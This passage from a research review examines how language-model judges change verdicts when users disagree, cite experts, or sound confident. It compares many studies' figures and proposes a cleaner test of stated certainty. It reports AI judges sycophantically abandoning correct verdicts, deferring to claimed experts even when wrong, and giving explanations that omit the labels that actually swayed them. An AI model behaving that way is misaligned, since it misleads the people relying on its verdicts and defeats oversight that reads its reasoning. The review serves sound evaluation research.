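| Does the reply refuse? (yes or no) | 8.0% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 40.7% | 69.2% | 67.7% |
| How far does it refuse? (1–5) | 8.3% | 27.3% | 22.6% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 64.8% |

In the first row, the judges almost never changed their verdicts on a plain repeat, yet changed 30% of them when the user disagreed and gave a reason. A developer who checked only whether a judge repeats its verdicts would have missed this. The judges also differed greatly. Averaged over all kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%.

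But these judges read replies to prompts such as "Would you support the position that …?" and decided whether each reply hedged or refused, not which political argument was better. A judge can reverse its verdict on whether a caveat counts as hedging without changing its position on the political question. On the two-way scale, 87.5% of the flips on this task were toward "hedged", perhaps because the instructions counted caveats as hedging and a challenger could point to one. On the five-point scale, most flips went the other way.

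The researchers also chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure. The user's view and argument flipped 12.6% of verdicts in a random sample from one safety dataset, compared with 17.9% in the harder sample. This selection may matter less for debates, since people usually debate questions on which they disagree. In the same safety dataset, the claim about three reviewers flipped 37.0% of two-way verdicts on items that divided human annotators and 26.6% on items where they all agreed.

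A bigger obstacle is that all the pressure came after the verdict, so the political rows don't show how the model would judge a debate if it were given the user's view at the same time.

On the datasets with benchmark labels, 56 to 63% of the flips under scripted pressure moved away from the label, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. These figures alone don't establish the Meta researchers' conclusion that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, because a judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 items right and then flips 20 verdicts, 12 of them away from the label. Its accuracy falls to 66%, but it has flipped only 17% of its right verdicts, compared with 27% of its wrong ones, so it is still more likely to change a verdict that is wrong.

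### Why the figures have no common average

The table lists the studies roughly by how closely their setups match one in which a model sees a bare opinion before giving a verdict. *Jagged Judges* comes last, although its models are the only ones listed that worked as judges in the ordinary sense.

| Study | Design | Cue | Material | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues | Rating with and without the cue | User's view and a number, sometimes a claimed consensus | 25 moral scenarios | 1.2 to 2.6 points toward −5, almost none toward +5 |
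| Sharma and colleagues | Comments with and without the cue | User likes or dislikes the text | Arguments, poems, maths | Warmer or cooler comments, size unknown |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Forced choice, then advice | User leans toward one side | 50 policy questions | Three of six models mostly follow the user |
| Kaur | Answer with and without the cue | One argument | 62 political propositions | 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from −2 to 2 |
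| Li and colleagues | Observer's verdict, then reply to the user | User is the narrator | 200 moral conflicts | 28 to 46% of critical verdicts disappear |
| Cheng and colleagues | Both sides told separately | User narrates one side | 1,591 moral conflicts | Both parties cleared in 15 to 68% of pairs |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Five turns with users on opposite sides | User's view and arguments | 38 mostly contested topics | User mirrored on 5 to 79% of topics when asked, 8 to 95% when the user argues |
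| *Jagged Judges* | Verdict, then up to ten challenges | User's view and an argument | Replies to political prompts | 30 to 36% of yes-or-no verdicts flip |

Some of these figures are points on a scale, some are shares of verdicts, and some are shares of topics, so they would not be comparable even if they were all converted to percentages.

A study's estimate of how often users sway a judge depends on which motions and users it includes. Suppose a judge considers 100 motions, and 40 of them are close enough for a user's opinion to tip the verdict either way. If every user disagrees with the judge's initial verdict, 40% of the verdicts flip. If only half the users disagree, about 20% flip. If researchers present each motion twice, with users on opposite sides, the verdict matches the user's opinion both times on 40% of the motions. If they include only the close motions, that figure rises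 to 100%.

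## Whether a claimed expert view moves the judge more, and in the right direction

In the road-charging debate, a user could replace "I think the second side is wrong" with "most transport economists think the second side is wrong". If models give extra weight to expert opinion, the new wording should move the verdict further. The verdict won't necessarily improve, because the economists may be mistaken or the user may have invented their view.

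### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, attributed the same answers to different sources. They took 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (short moral scenarios with benchmark labels). Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 answered each question first without seeing anyone else's answer, and then again with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The line credited the answer to experts, friends or other language models, in groups of one, three, five or nine. The group's answer was randomly set to be correct half the time.

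In a second experiment, one person and one AI gave opposite answers. When the model changed its blind answer, the researchers checked whether it had switched to the person's answer or the AI's.

| Dataset | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models | Changes that favoured an expert over an AI | Changes that favoured a friend over an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
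| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

Nine experts who gave a wrong answer swayed the judge models far more than nine other models who did, while nine friends had about as much influence as nine models (within 2 percentage points). The experts' advantage over models was 25 points on moral questions, 23.5 on StrategyQA and 20.5 on BoolQ. So the judges gave experts about as much extra weight on moral questions as on factual ones, even though it is much less clear who counts as a "domain expert" on moral questions.

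The 63.9% overstates the experts' effect because it includes wrong answers the models would have given without a suggestion. In the blind condition, the four models matched between 61.7% and 86.7% of the moral labels, so they chose the other answer 13 to 38% of the time unprompted. Much of the 38.7% for nine wrong models may therefore not be due to influence. The 25-point difference between the two figures is a better measure, since both include these mistakes.

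On BoolQ, nine wrong experts shifted Llama's log-odds by 7.97 toward their answer, compared with 3.70 for nine models and 2.31 for nine friends. By Bayes' rule, a shift of 7.97 is justified if the nine experts are independent and each is right 71% of the time. The researchers did not state in the prompt that these experts were right only half the time, so following them was not obviously unreasonable. The more doubtful assumption is that nine experts in the same field make independent mistakes.

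When an expert and an AI disagreed, models rarely changed their answers. On moral questions, they did so in 12.7% of cases, moving toward the expert in about 10 of every 100 cases and toward the AI in about 2. When a friend and an AI disagreed, more of the changes favoured the AI. However, the AI's answer comes last in the sample prompt, so order could explain part of this preference.

Brown and colleagues asked judges to check AI agents' work. The judges deferred more often to a confident expert than to someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work.

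The wording of the request matters too. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed consensus of ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford flipped 97.5% of moral judgments. The message ended with the question "how would you revise your judgment?", which is almost an instruction to change the answer.

### When the user claims to be the expert

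Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report an apparently contradictory result in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This rate hardly changed when the user also claimed beginner, intermediate or expert knowledge of the subject, and the researchers conclude that sycophancy is "opinion-driven, not authority-driven".

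Bajaj and Tiganj described other people as experts, while this test described the user as one. That difference could explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues collected the data to check this by repeating the experiment with the same descriptions in the third person, so that the wrong belief belonged to someone other than the user, either a novice or an expert. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer.

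| Model | User is a novice | User is an expert | Someone else, a novice | Someone else, an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
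| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

The first half of the table supports the claim about users. Six of the seven models followed a self-described expert slightly less than a self-described novice. Pythia followed the expert 7.2 points more, which exceeds the 4.4-point maximum the paper reports for variation within any one model.

The second half shows that expertise can matter when the expert is someone other than the user. The first four models, which were trained to follow instructions, followed a third-party expert 6 to 11 points more often than a third-party novice. The other three showed no consistent effect. The two studies therefore mostly agree that other people's credentials affect models' answers, while the user's own seem to have no effect.

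This does not fully reconcile them, because all seven models still followed a novice user more often than an expert who was not the user. Yao and colleagues found something similar in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where "I insist the answer is B" generally had more effect than a professor's plain statement. Yet when a professor and a user endorsed different wrong answers, the four recent models tested chose the professor's answer more often. Newer models may give experts more weight than users, but these studies also differ in their wording and questions.

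Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to models not representing the user's expertise internally. In Llama's late-layer activations, prompts from novice and expert users overlapped almost completely. But prompts about third-party novices and experts overlapped too, even though Llama's rate of following the wrong answer rose from 24% with novices to 35% with experts. So overlap in this kind of analysis does not establish that the model ignores the information.

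This suggests that "as a transport economist, I think the second side is wrong" may sway a debate judge little more than the same opinion without the credential. A statement about what other economists think could sway the judge more than the same statement about laypeople. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from small models answering factual questions.

### From first-year student to physician

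If models treat expertise as a sign of reliability, more senior sources should have more influence. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam tested 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions in algebra, law and medicine (*Who Endorsed It?*, 2026). They added one line after each question, naming a person's rank and preferred answer. In medicine, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician.

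They highlight a version of DeepSeek-R1 that correctly answered 54.3% of MedQA's medical exam questions without a cue. The figures below are changes in its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source | When the source was right | When the source was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

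The physician had by far the most influence, both when right and when wrong. Oddly, the first row shows that the model became less accurate when a first-year student gave it the right answer. Two Gemma models also lost 8 to 9 points in that condition, and gained 1 to 2 when the student was wrong. They may avoid a beginner's answer, which would make sense only if first-year students did worse than chance.

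Mammen and colleagues describe a consistent hierarchy across subjects, but the effect sometimes barely changes with the claimed level of expertise. On algebra, the same DeepSeek model lost 20.9 points when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer and 22.8 when a professor did. Qwen 2.5 14B, also on algebra, gained 18.5 points when the student endorsed a wrong answer, but it had scored only 29.5% without a cue, so the gain probably reflects an unreliable baseline.

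A likely cause is that the researchers read each answer directly from the model's scores for the option letters, before the model could write out any reasoning. This was true of the study's "reasoning models" too, so the result does not establish that reasoning fails to protect a model from authority.

They also looked for a representation of expertise inside the models. They recorded activations for correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without mentioning either role, and subtracted the average difference between the two from the model's activations as it answered new questions. On one medical dataset, when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, this brought accuracy back toward its original level. The models evidently represent something related to expertise that affects how much they defer to a named physician, though none of the questions were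 about morality.

### Labels that judges do not mention

Of these experiments, the one in *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) is the closest to a debate, because its judges compared two texts. GPT-4o read 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written for Reddit users. The prompt attributed one answer to a human expert and the other to an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer had the expert label and in 44% when the second answer had it.

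The expert label had an 18-point effect, compared with 7 points for a label that said only "human author". With 100 pairs, the 7-point effect could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two effects. The researchers did not test the expert label on their other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, or on their second dataset, which consisted of short stories. The label also identified an author without stating an opinion about which answer was better. It resembles telling a judge that an economist wrote the second side's speech, rather than that economists agree with it.

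No explanation from either judge mentioned any of the labels. The explanations cited the clarity or completeness of the answers, even in pairs where swapping the labels changed the choice. A developer who reads a judge's explanations to check for deference to experts may therefore miss cases where the expert label affected the verdict. Swapping the label and running the judge again is a much better check.

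### Following right and wrong experts

Influence is only a problem if the judge follows bad advice too readily. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) measured how often nine models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, follow good and bad advice. The models answered 1,000 factual questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU and 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, all with two options. The researchers then added a note claiming that experts, or most respondents, favoured one option. The notes came in three strengths and supported either the benchmark label or the other option. With three versions of the instructions, this made 36 conditions per question and 972,000 responses in total.

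Their two measures are:

- The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of answers matching the label that the model abandons when the note points away from the label.
- The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of answers not matching the label that the model corrects when the note points toward it.

Their ratio, A = BCR/HCR, is above 1 if the model accepts helpful advice more often than harmful advice. Under the strongest notes, the averages were:

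| Questions | Blind accuracy | HCR | BCR | Average A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models distinguish good advice from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. Claimed experts moved moral answers more than claimed majorities did (HCRs of 40.2% and 34.3%), but the ratio was close to 1 for both.

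The factual figure of 1.58 overstates the typical ratio because it is the mean across nine models, and a few high values, such as 3.26 for GPT-4o, raise it considerably. The median is 1.32, and dividing the average BCR by the average HCR gives 1.26. Three models had ratios below 1 on factual questions, so they followed harmful advice more readily than helpful advice.

### What a ratio of 1 can show

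The moral result has a more serious problem. Blind accuracy on the moral questions was 50.3%, and guessing between two equally common answers would score 50%. The labels therefore had almost no relation to the models' blind answers, so we should expect a ratio near 1 from nearly any model.

Both rates measure how often the model switches after a note endorses the other answer. They differ only in whether the label matched the model's first answer. If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers and to how firmly it holds them, they divide the cases into two random groups, and the switch rate will be about the same in both, however good the model's judgment is.

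Suppose a model is firm about 60 of 100 questions and unsure about the other 40. When experts disagree with it, it changes 10% of its firm answers and 60% of its unsure ones, regardless of whether the experts are right. On factual questions, its firm answers are all correct, and its unsure answers are guesses, half of them correct. On moral questions, half of the answers in each group match the labels.

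| Questions | Answers matching the label | Answers not matching | HCR | BCR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 60 firm, 20 unsure | 20 unsure | 18/80 = 22.5% | 12/20 = 60% | 2.7 |
| Moral | 30 firm, 20 unsure | 30 firm, 20 unsure | 15/50 = 30% | 15/50 = 30% | 1.0 |

The model responds to experts in the same way on both kinds of question, yet its ratio is 2.7 on factual questions and 1.0 on the other kind. The factual ratio is high because the model's mistakes are all on questions where it was unsure, not because it recognises good advice.

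The example also fits two of Kim and Flanigan's other results. Its HCR is higher on moral questions, as theirs was on average. They also found that more accurate models had higher HCRs on factual questions (a correlation of 0.82) but not on moral ones. We would expect this if a more accurate model's remaining factual mistakes are mostly on questions where it is unsure, and if the moral labels are unrelated to any model's views.

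A model that could not distinguish good moral advice from bad would also have a ratio near 1, so the experiment is compatible with Kim and Flanigan's conclusion but is weak evidence for it.

Kim and Flanigan interpret chance-level accuracy as a sign that moral questions give models less to check advice against. But GPT-4o matched only 48.6% of their labels, while the models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment matched 62 to 87% on questions from the same ETHICS dataset. The studies used different models and samples, but the difference is large enough that something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan converted the scenarios into a choice between options A and B.

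### Confident answers and consensus answers

In the first of two checks on whether difficult or ambiguous questions explain their results, Kim and Flanigan kept only answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.9. Misleading notes overturned 41.2% of these answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. This is some evidence that confidence protects moral answers less than factual ones. However, the check pools answers from seven of the nine models, and the models that are often confident may also be the ones that switch most.

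This check doesn't address the objection about chance accuracy, because even a confident answer can match an unrelated label only by luck. For confident answers, Kim and Flanigan report only the HCR, so there is no ratio to examine.

The second check kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models had given the same blind answer. The moral ratio was 0.94 and the factual ratio was 1.77. The case counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions (67%) passed this filter, compared with about 18% if the models had answered at random. Despite this agreement, the models' answers to these questions matched the labels only 51% of the time.

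Neither check resolves the objection. The consensus check removes questions on which the models disagree with each other, but it doesn't make the labels more informative. The models may have shared moral views that the labels did not capture. They may also have shared a preference for one option letter, which would give about 50% accuracy because the researchers made each letter correct equally often.

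A better test would use moral questions on which the models match the labels well above chance. It would also compare right and wrong answers in which the model had equal confidence, so that a higher BCR could not just reflect lower confidence in the wrong answers. The labels would still be conventions, so the result would show only whether models follow experts more readily toward the conventional answer than away from it.

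### Reasoning first, or judging independently

Kim and Flanigan also tried two changes to the instructions. One asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer and told the model to ignore "irrelevant social noise". The other told it not to follow outside consensus unless the evidence supported it.

| Instructions | Moral HCR | Moral BCR | Moral A | Factual A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 | 1.58 |
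| Reason first | 50.7% | 51.0% | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.18 | 1.95 |

Reasoning made models follow the notes more often on average. GPT-4o's moral HCR rose from 13.1% to 34.1%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 11.5% to 90.7%. The paper reports increases for seven models, but its table shows only six, and decreases for GPT-4o mini, Mistral 24B and Qwen3 14B. When the researchers let GPT-4o reason at length about moral questions with an expert note, its HCR reached 56.0%, compared with about 10% without reasoning. Reasoning can change an answer even without a note, so if the researchers counted changes from blind answers given without reasoning, some of the increase may not be due to the experts.

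They then classified 500 explanations from cases where a model had followed a misleading note. In 34.8% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right answer but the model gave the other one. This happened in 16.0% of the moral cases, while in 81.6% of the moral cases the reasoning itself was faulty and supported the note's answer. One such explanation was that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted and therefore morally acceptable. Very few explanations in either group gave the note as their only reason, so deference would again have been hard to spot by reading them.

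The instruction to judge independently lowered the moral HCR in all nine models, but it reduced helpful changes by nearly as much. The moral ratio stayed nearly constant, which the researchers take as evidence that prompting cannot make models more selective about moral advice. But with labels unrelated to the models' views, the ratio would stay near 1 even if the instruction had improved their judgment. On factual questions, where the labels do carry information, the ratio rose from 1.58 to 1.95. Such an instruction can clearly make a model follow claimed experts less often, but whether it improves moral verdicts is untested.

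## Whether a debater's confidence sways the judge

When a debater for road charging says, "I am certain that my side is right," the statement expresses confidence without adding an argument. But a debater who sounds sure may also use better rhetoric, such as a vivid story about a child with asthma, or make more arguments, such as citing traffic figures from another city. A good judge should respond to the figures, but not to a claim of certainty that the debater would make for whichever side they were assigned.

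Most experiments vary a debater's confidence and the quality of its arguments together. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to adopt its opponent's answer when the opponent reported higher confidence. The researchers could not tell whether the models were swayed by the reported confidence or by better critiques from the more confident opponents.

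### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used factual questions from TruthfulQA, many of which invite a common misconception. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, and another defended a false answer in emotional language without expressing any doubt. A third copy read both in random order, picked the answer it thought correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each debate lasted one turn, so neither debater could reply to the other.

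The researchers combined the judge's rating with a probability taken from its internal scores for the two answers. A rating of 4 out of 5 and an internal probability of 0.92, for example, give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. They then calculated a confidence-weighted persuasion override rate:

(sum of the judge's confidence in its wrong verdicts) / (sum of its confidence in all its verdicts)

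Suppose a judge decides four debates, getting one wrong with a confidence of 0.736 and three right with confidences of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The false side won 25% of the debates, but its win rate weighted by the judge's confidence is 0.736 / 2.236, or about 33%. If the judge's confidence in the wrong verdict had been 0.30, the weighted rate would have been about 17%.

Confidence in a verdict affects this measure only relative to the judge's confidence in its other verdicts. A judge with a confidence of 0.90 in every verdict gets the same weighted rate as one with 0.30, if they make the same number of mistakes. A judge can therefore get a high rate just by being wrong often, so a high rate doesn't establish that it was confidently wrong, as Agarwal and Khanna suggest it does.

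They tested five judges with answers limited to between 30 and 300 words, and charted the results without listing the rates:

| Judge | Weighted rate as answers got longer | Confidence in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | Fell, then stayed fairly low | Own rating stayed fairly high |
| Qwen 14B | Fell at 90 to 120 words | Dropped with longer answers |
| Granite 3.2 8B | Fell, then rose again by 300 words | Fairly steady |
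| Mistral 7B | Fell, then climbed after 120 words | Fairly steady |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fell, then rose again by 300 words | Dropped with longer answers |

These patterns are weak evidence about the effect of certainty. On whether sharks can get cancer, the false answer began, "Absolutely not. Sharks possess a unique immune system." The word "absolutely" signals certainty, but the second sentence is an argument, though a bad one. The researchers also never presented the same falsehood in neutral language. A small model could plausibly already believe a misconception like this one, and it would then choose the false answer whatever the tone.

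### Hedged, neutral and emphatic answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used a cleaner test, adding short phrases to answers without changing their content. Some phrases were emphatic, such as "very confidently", and others were hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but". In one task, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, presented in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the correct one.

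| Judge | Both neutral | Correct answer emphatic, other neutral | Correct answer hedged, other neutral | Correct answer hedged, other emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

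All five judges preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording, and emphatic to hedged. They chose the correct answer 2 to 10 percentage points less often when it was emphatic than when it was neutral, and 5 to 30 points less often when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, they chose it slightly more often if the wrong answer was emphatic than if it was neutral.

The stronger judges were steadier in this task. They may have been better at discounting tone, or they may have found the right answer more obvious, which would also make them change their verdicts less often. GPT-4o was much less steady in a second task, where judges used a reference answer to mark a single reply as correct or incorrect. It accepted 92.7% of one set of correct replies when they were neutral, 91.2% when they were emphatic and 73.7% when they were hedged.

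Human judges on this second task were 87.3% accurate with neutral or emphatic replies and 87.0% accurate with hedged ones. But they had the reference answer and could check whether the reply matched it, so this is only weak evidence that people ignore tone when they have to work out for themselves who is right.

Hedging mattered more when neither answer was clearly better. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Debates on contested motions are probably more like these comparisons than a choice between a right and a wrong answer.

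### Do current judges still penalise hedging?

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models as reviewers of scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference submissions in a more confident style and in a more hedged one, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

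| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers gave the hedged version a lower average score than the original, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma clearly preferred the confident version to the original. Even small differences in score can change decisions near an acceptance threshold. With the threshold at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of papers, and the hedged version but not the confident one for 2.8%. Sonnet also agreed best with human reviewers among the three models compared with them, so a model can agree well with people overall and still strongly prefer confident prose.

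The two studies suggest that hedging lowers judges' opinion of a text more than emphasis raises it. The newer evidence is weaker than it looks, because the hedged rewrites changed the papers much more than the confident rewrites did. The hedged rewrites added about 12 hedges per thousand words, while the confident ones added about one "booster", a word such as "clearly" or "certainly".

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also edited hedges and boosters separately. Adding about six hedges per thousand words to the confident papers lowered Sonnet's score in 39% of cases and raised it in 6%. Removing about two boosters per thousand words lowered it in 23% and raised it in 14%. The net effects, 33 percentage points for six hedges and 9 for two boosters, are roughly the same per word. Removing boosters made no clear difference to GPT-5.5's or Gemini's scores.

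Adding boosters to the hedged papers lowered the scores from all three models, so emphasis is not always an advantage. However, simple word-substitution rules made these edits, so awkward sentences may explain some of the drop. Hedging can also weaken the claim itself, and a reviewer could reasonably give a lower score to a paper that "may suggest" a result than to one that "demonstrates" it.

Judges favour an assertive style in some direct comparisons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries with equivalent content and made one summary in each pair more assertive. That summary's share of verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, or by 8 to 14 points when the judges had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller shifts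 could be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that emphasis hurts an answer. The reason may be that the 2024 test used conspicuous phrases, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Judges may dislike such odd sentences but still favour a text that is assertive throughout.

Tapwal and colleagues cut the shift to between 0 and 2 points by having judges first write notes with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone. But judges using this method declared a tie in 82 to 94% of comparisons between equivalent summaries when they saw no cue. A debate judge that has to name a winner can't declare a tie, so the method may protect it less.

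### When both debaters expect to win

A judge would have some reason to favour confident debaters if they were usually right. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, examined how confident models are when debating policy motions adapted from a school debating championship. Ten models took part in three-round debates, and after each speech they privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. The table shows the average bets, which can be read as percentage chances of winning.

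| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| A copy, told that the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

When two copies of one model debate each other, exactly one side wins, so their chances of winning must average 50%, even if the motion favours one side. The copies' final bets averaged 75.2. The debaters also grew more confident after reading the case against them, though the increase was smaller when they were told in the prompt that each had an even chance.

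In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a bet of at least 75. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is slightly too strong, because each debater placed its last bet without access to the other's final speech. Both high bets could therefore have been justified in a particular debate, but well-calibrated debaters' bets could not average far above 50 over many debates. Asking the models to consider how the opponent might win limited the rise in confidence to about 3 points.

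A debater's confidence can be useful to a judge even if debaters are overconfident. If winners always bet 90 and losers always bet 75, a judge could pick the winner by comparing the bets. Prasad and Nguyen could not test this properly, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The bets were also private, so the study doesn't show how sure the speeches sounded or whether that swayed anyone.

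If models debating policy behave like models answering questions with known answers, comparing their confidence would probably tell a judge little about which side is stronger. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model discussed problems with each other and reported their confidence from 0 to 100. Qwen's average confidence was only 1.6 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral's confidence averaged 98.1 after debate, but it was right only 14.4% of the time. Llama's confidence was more informative, though the gap between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate (7.4 points) than when Llama checked its own work alone (9.3 points).

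### Moral and policy motions

No published experiment seems to have varied only a debater's certainty in a moral or policy debate. The adaptive persuader in *Jagged Judges* changed its arguments as well as its tone. A debater's beliefs can also matter, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* finds that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold.

The closest study of two-sided cases without a known right answer comes from law. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI advocates wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 versions of model judges decided the cases. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. The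 more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and about 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. These averages are slightly inflated because they include chance departures from 50%. With roughly 100 cases per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would appear to favour one advocate by about 4 points.

Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate content from presentation. In one version, the advocates received a summary of the legal arguments from the real case, which should have helped weaker advocates that had missed good points. For most judges, the stronger advocates' average advantage changed by less than 3 points. This suggests that presentation accounts for much of the advantage, but presentation includes clear structure and good explanation as well as a confident tone.

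There is also some evidence that language models reward firm language when they judge moral arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Gemma model write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, judge them in pairs and train on its own verdicts. Of the style features the researchers tracked, words such as "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with a high reward, and the model used them more after training. Its share of indirect, hedged replies to everyday personal conflicts fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The model's moral judgment did not improve, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

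These results don't establish that the judge rewarded certainty. Arguments with more "musts" may have been better in other ways, and in ethics "you must keep your promise" states an obligation, not how sure the speaker is. Words such as "may" and "might" also became more common during training. Appealing to emotion is different from expressing confidence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which used models as simulated jurors in controversial criminal cases, found that emotional statements could help or harm defendants.

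### How to isolate certainty

To isolate the effect of stated certainty, researchers could take finished debates on moral and policy motions and change only how sure each debater claims to be. Each speech would have a neutral version, a hedged one ("I am not certain that my side is right") and an emphatic one ("I am certain that my side is right"). The judge would see all nine combinations in both orders, with repeated runs to measure random variation. The hedged and emphatic sentences should match in length and number, so that neither has more effect just because there is more of it. Adding a neutral sentence, such as "I will now present my case", would show whether an extra sentence affects the judge even when it expresses no degree of certainty.

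The researchers should not edit the arguments themselves, because "charging drivers may reduce traffic" is a weaker claim than "charging drivers will reduce traffic". They could use word lists like van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, which include hedges such as "perhaps" and boosters such as "undoubtedly", to check that the original speeches are about equally confident.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) offers a partial model for testing whether a debater's confidence sways the judge. It compares GPT-4o's responses to another model's bare stance, a bare assertion, generic text and plausible but wrong reasoning, but those messages also differ in length and other surface features. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) makes a model answer immediately after reading the other messages, before it writes any reasoning of its own. Having a debate judge give a first verdict in the same way would show whether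 a shift in its verdict comes from reading the speeches or from the reasoning that follows.

Suppose the judge gives the first side a probability of 0.60 when both speeches are neutral, 0.45 when the first is hedged and 0.63 when it is emphatic. In log-odds, hedging lowers the first side's score by 0.61 and emphasis raises it by 0.13. Both shifts are mistakes whichever side is right, because the arguments are the same in all three cases and the debaters did not choose their sides.

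The researchers could then repeat the test and tell the judge that the sides were assigned at random. If the shifts disappeared, the judge had probably been treating certainty as a sign of what the debater knew. If the shifts remained, a preference for confident prose would be the more likely cause.

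## Whether larger models and preference training make the shift worse

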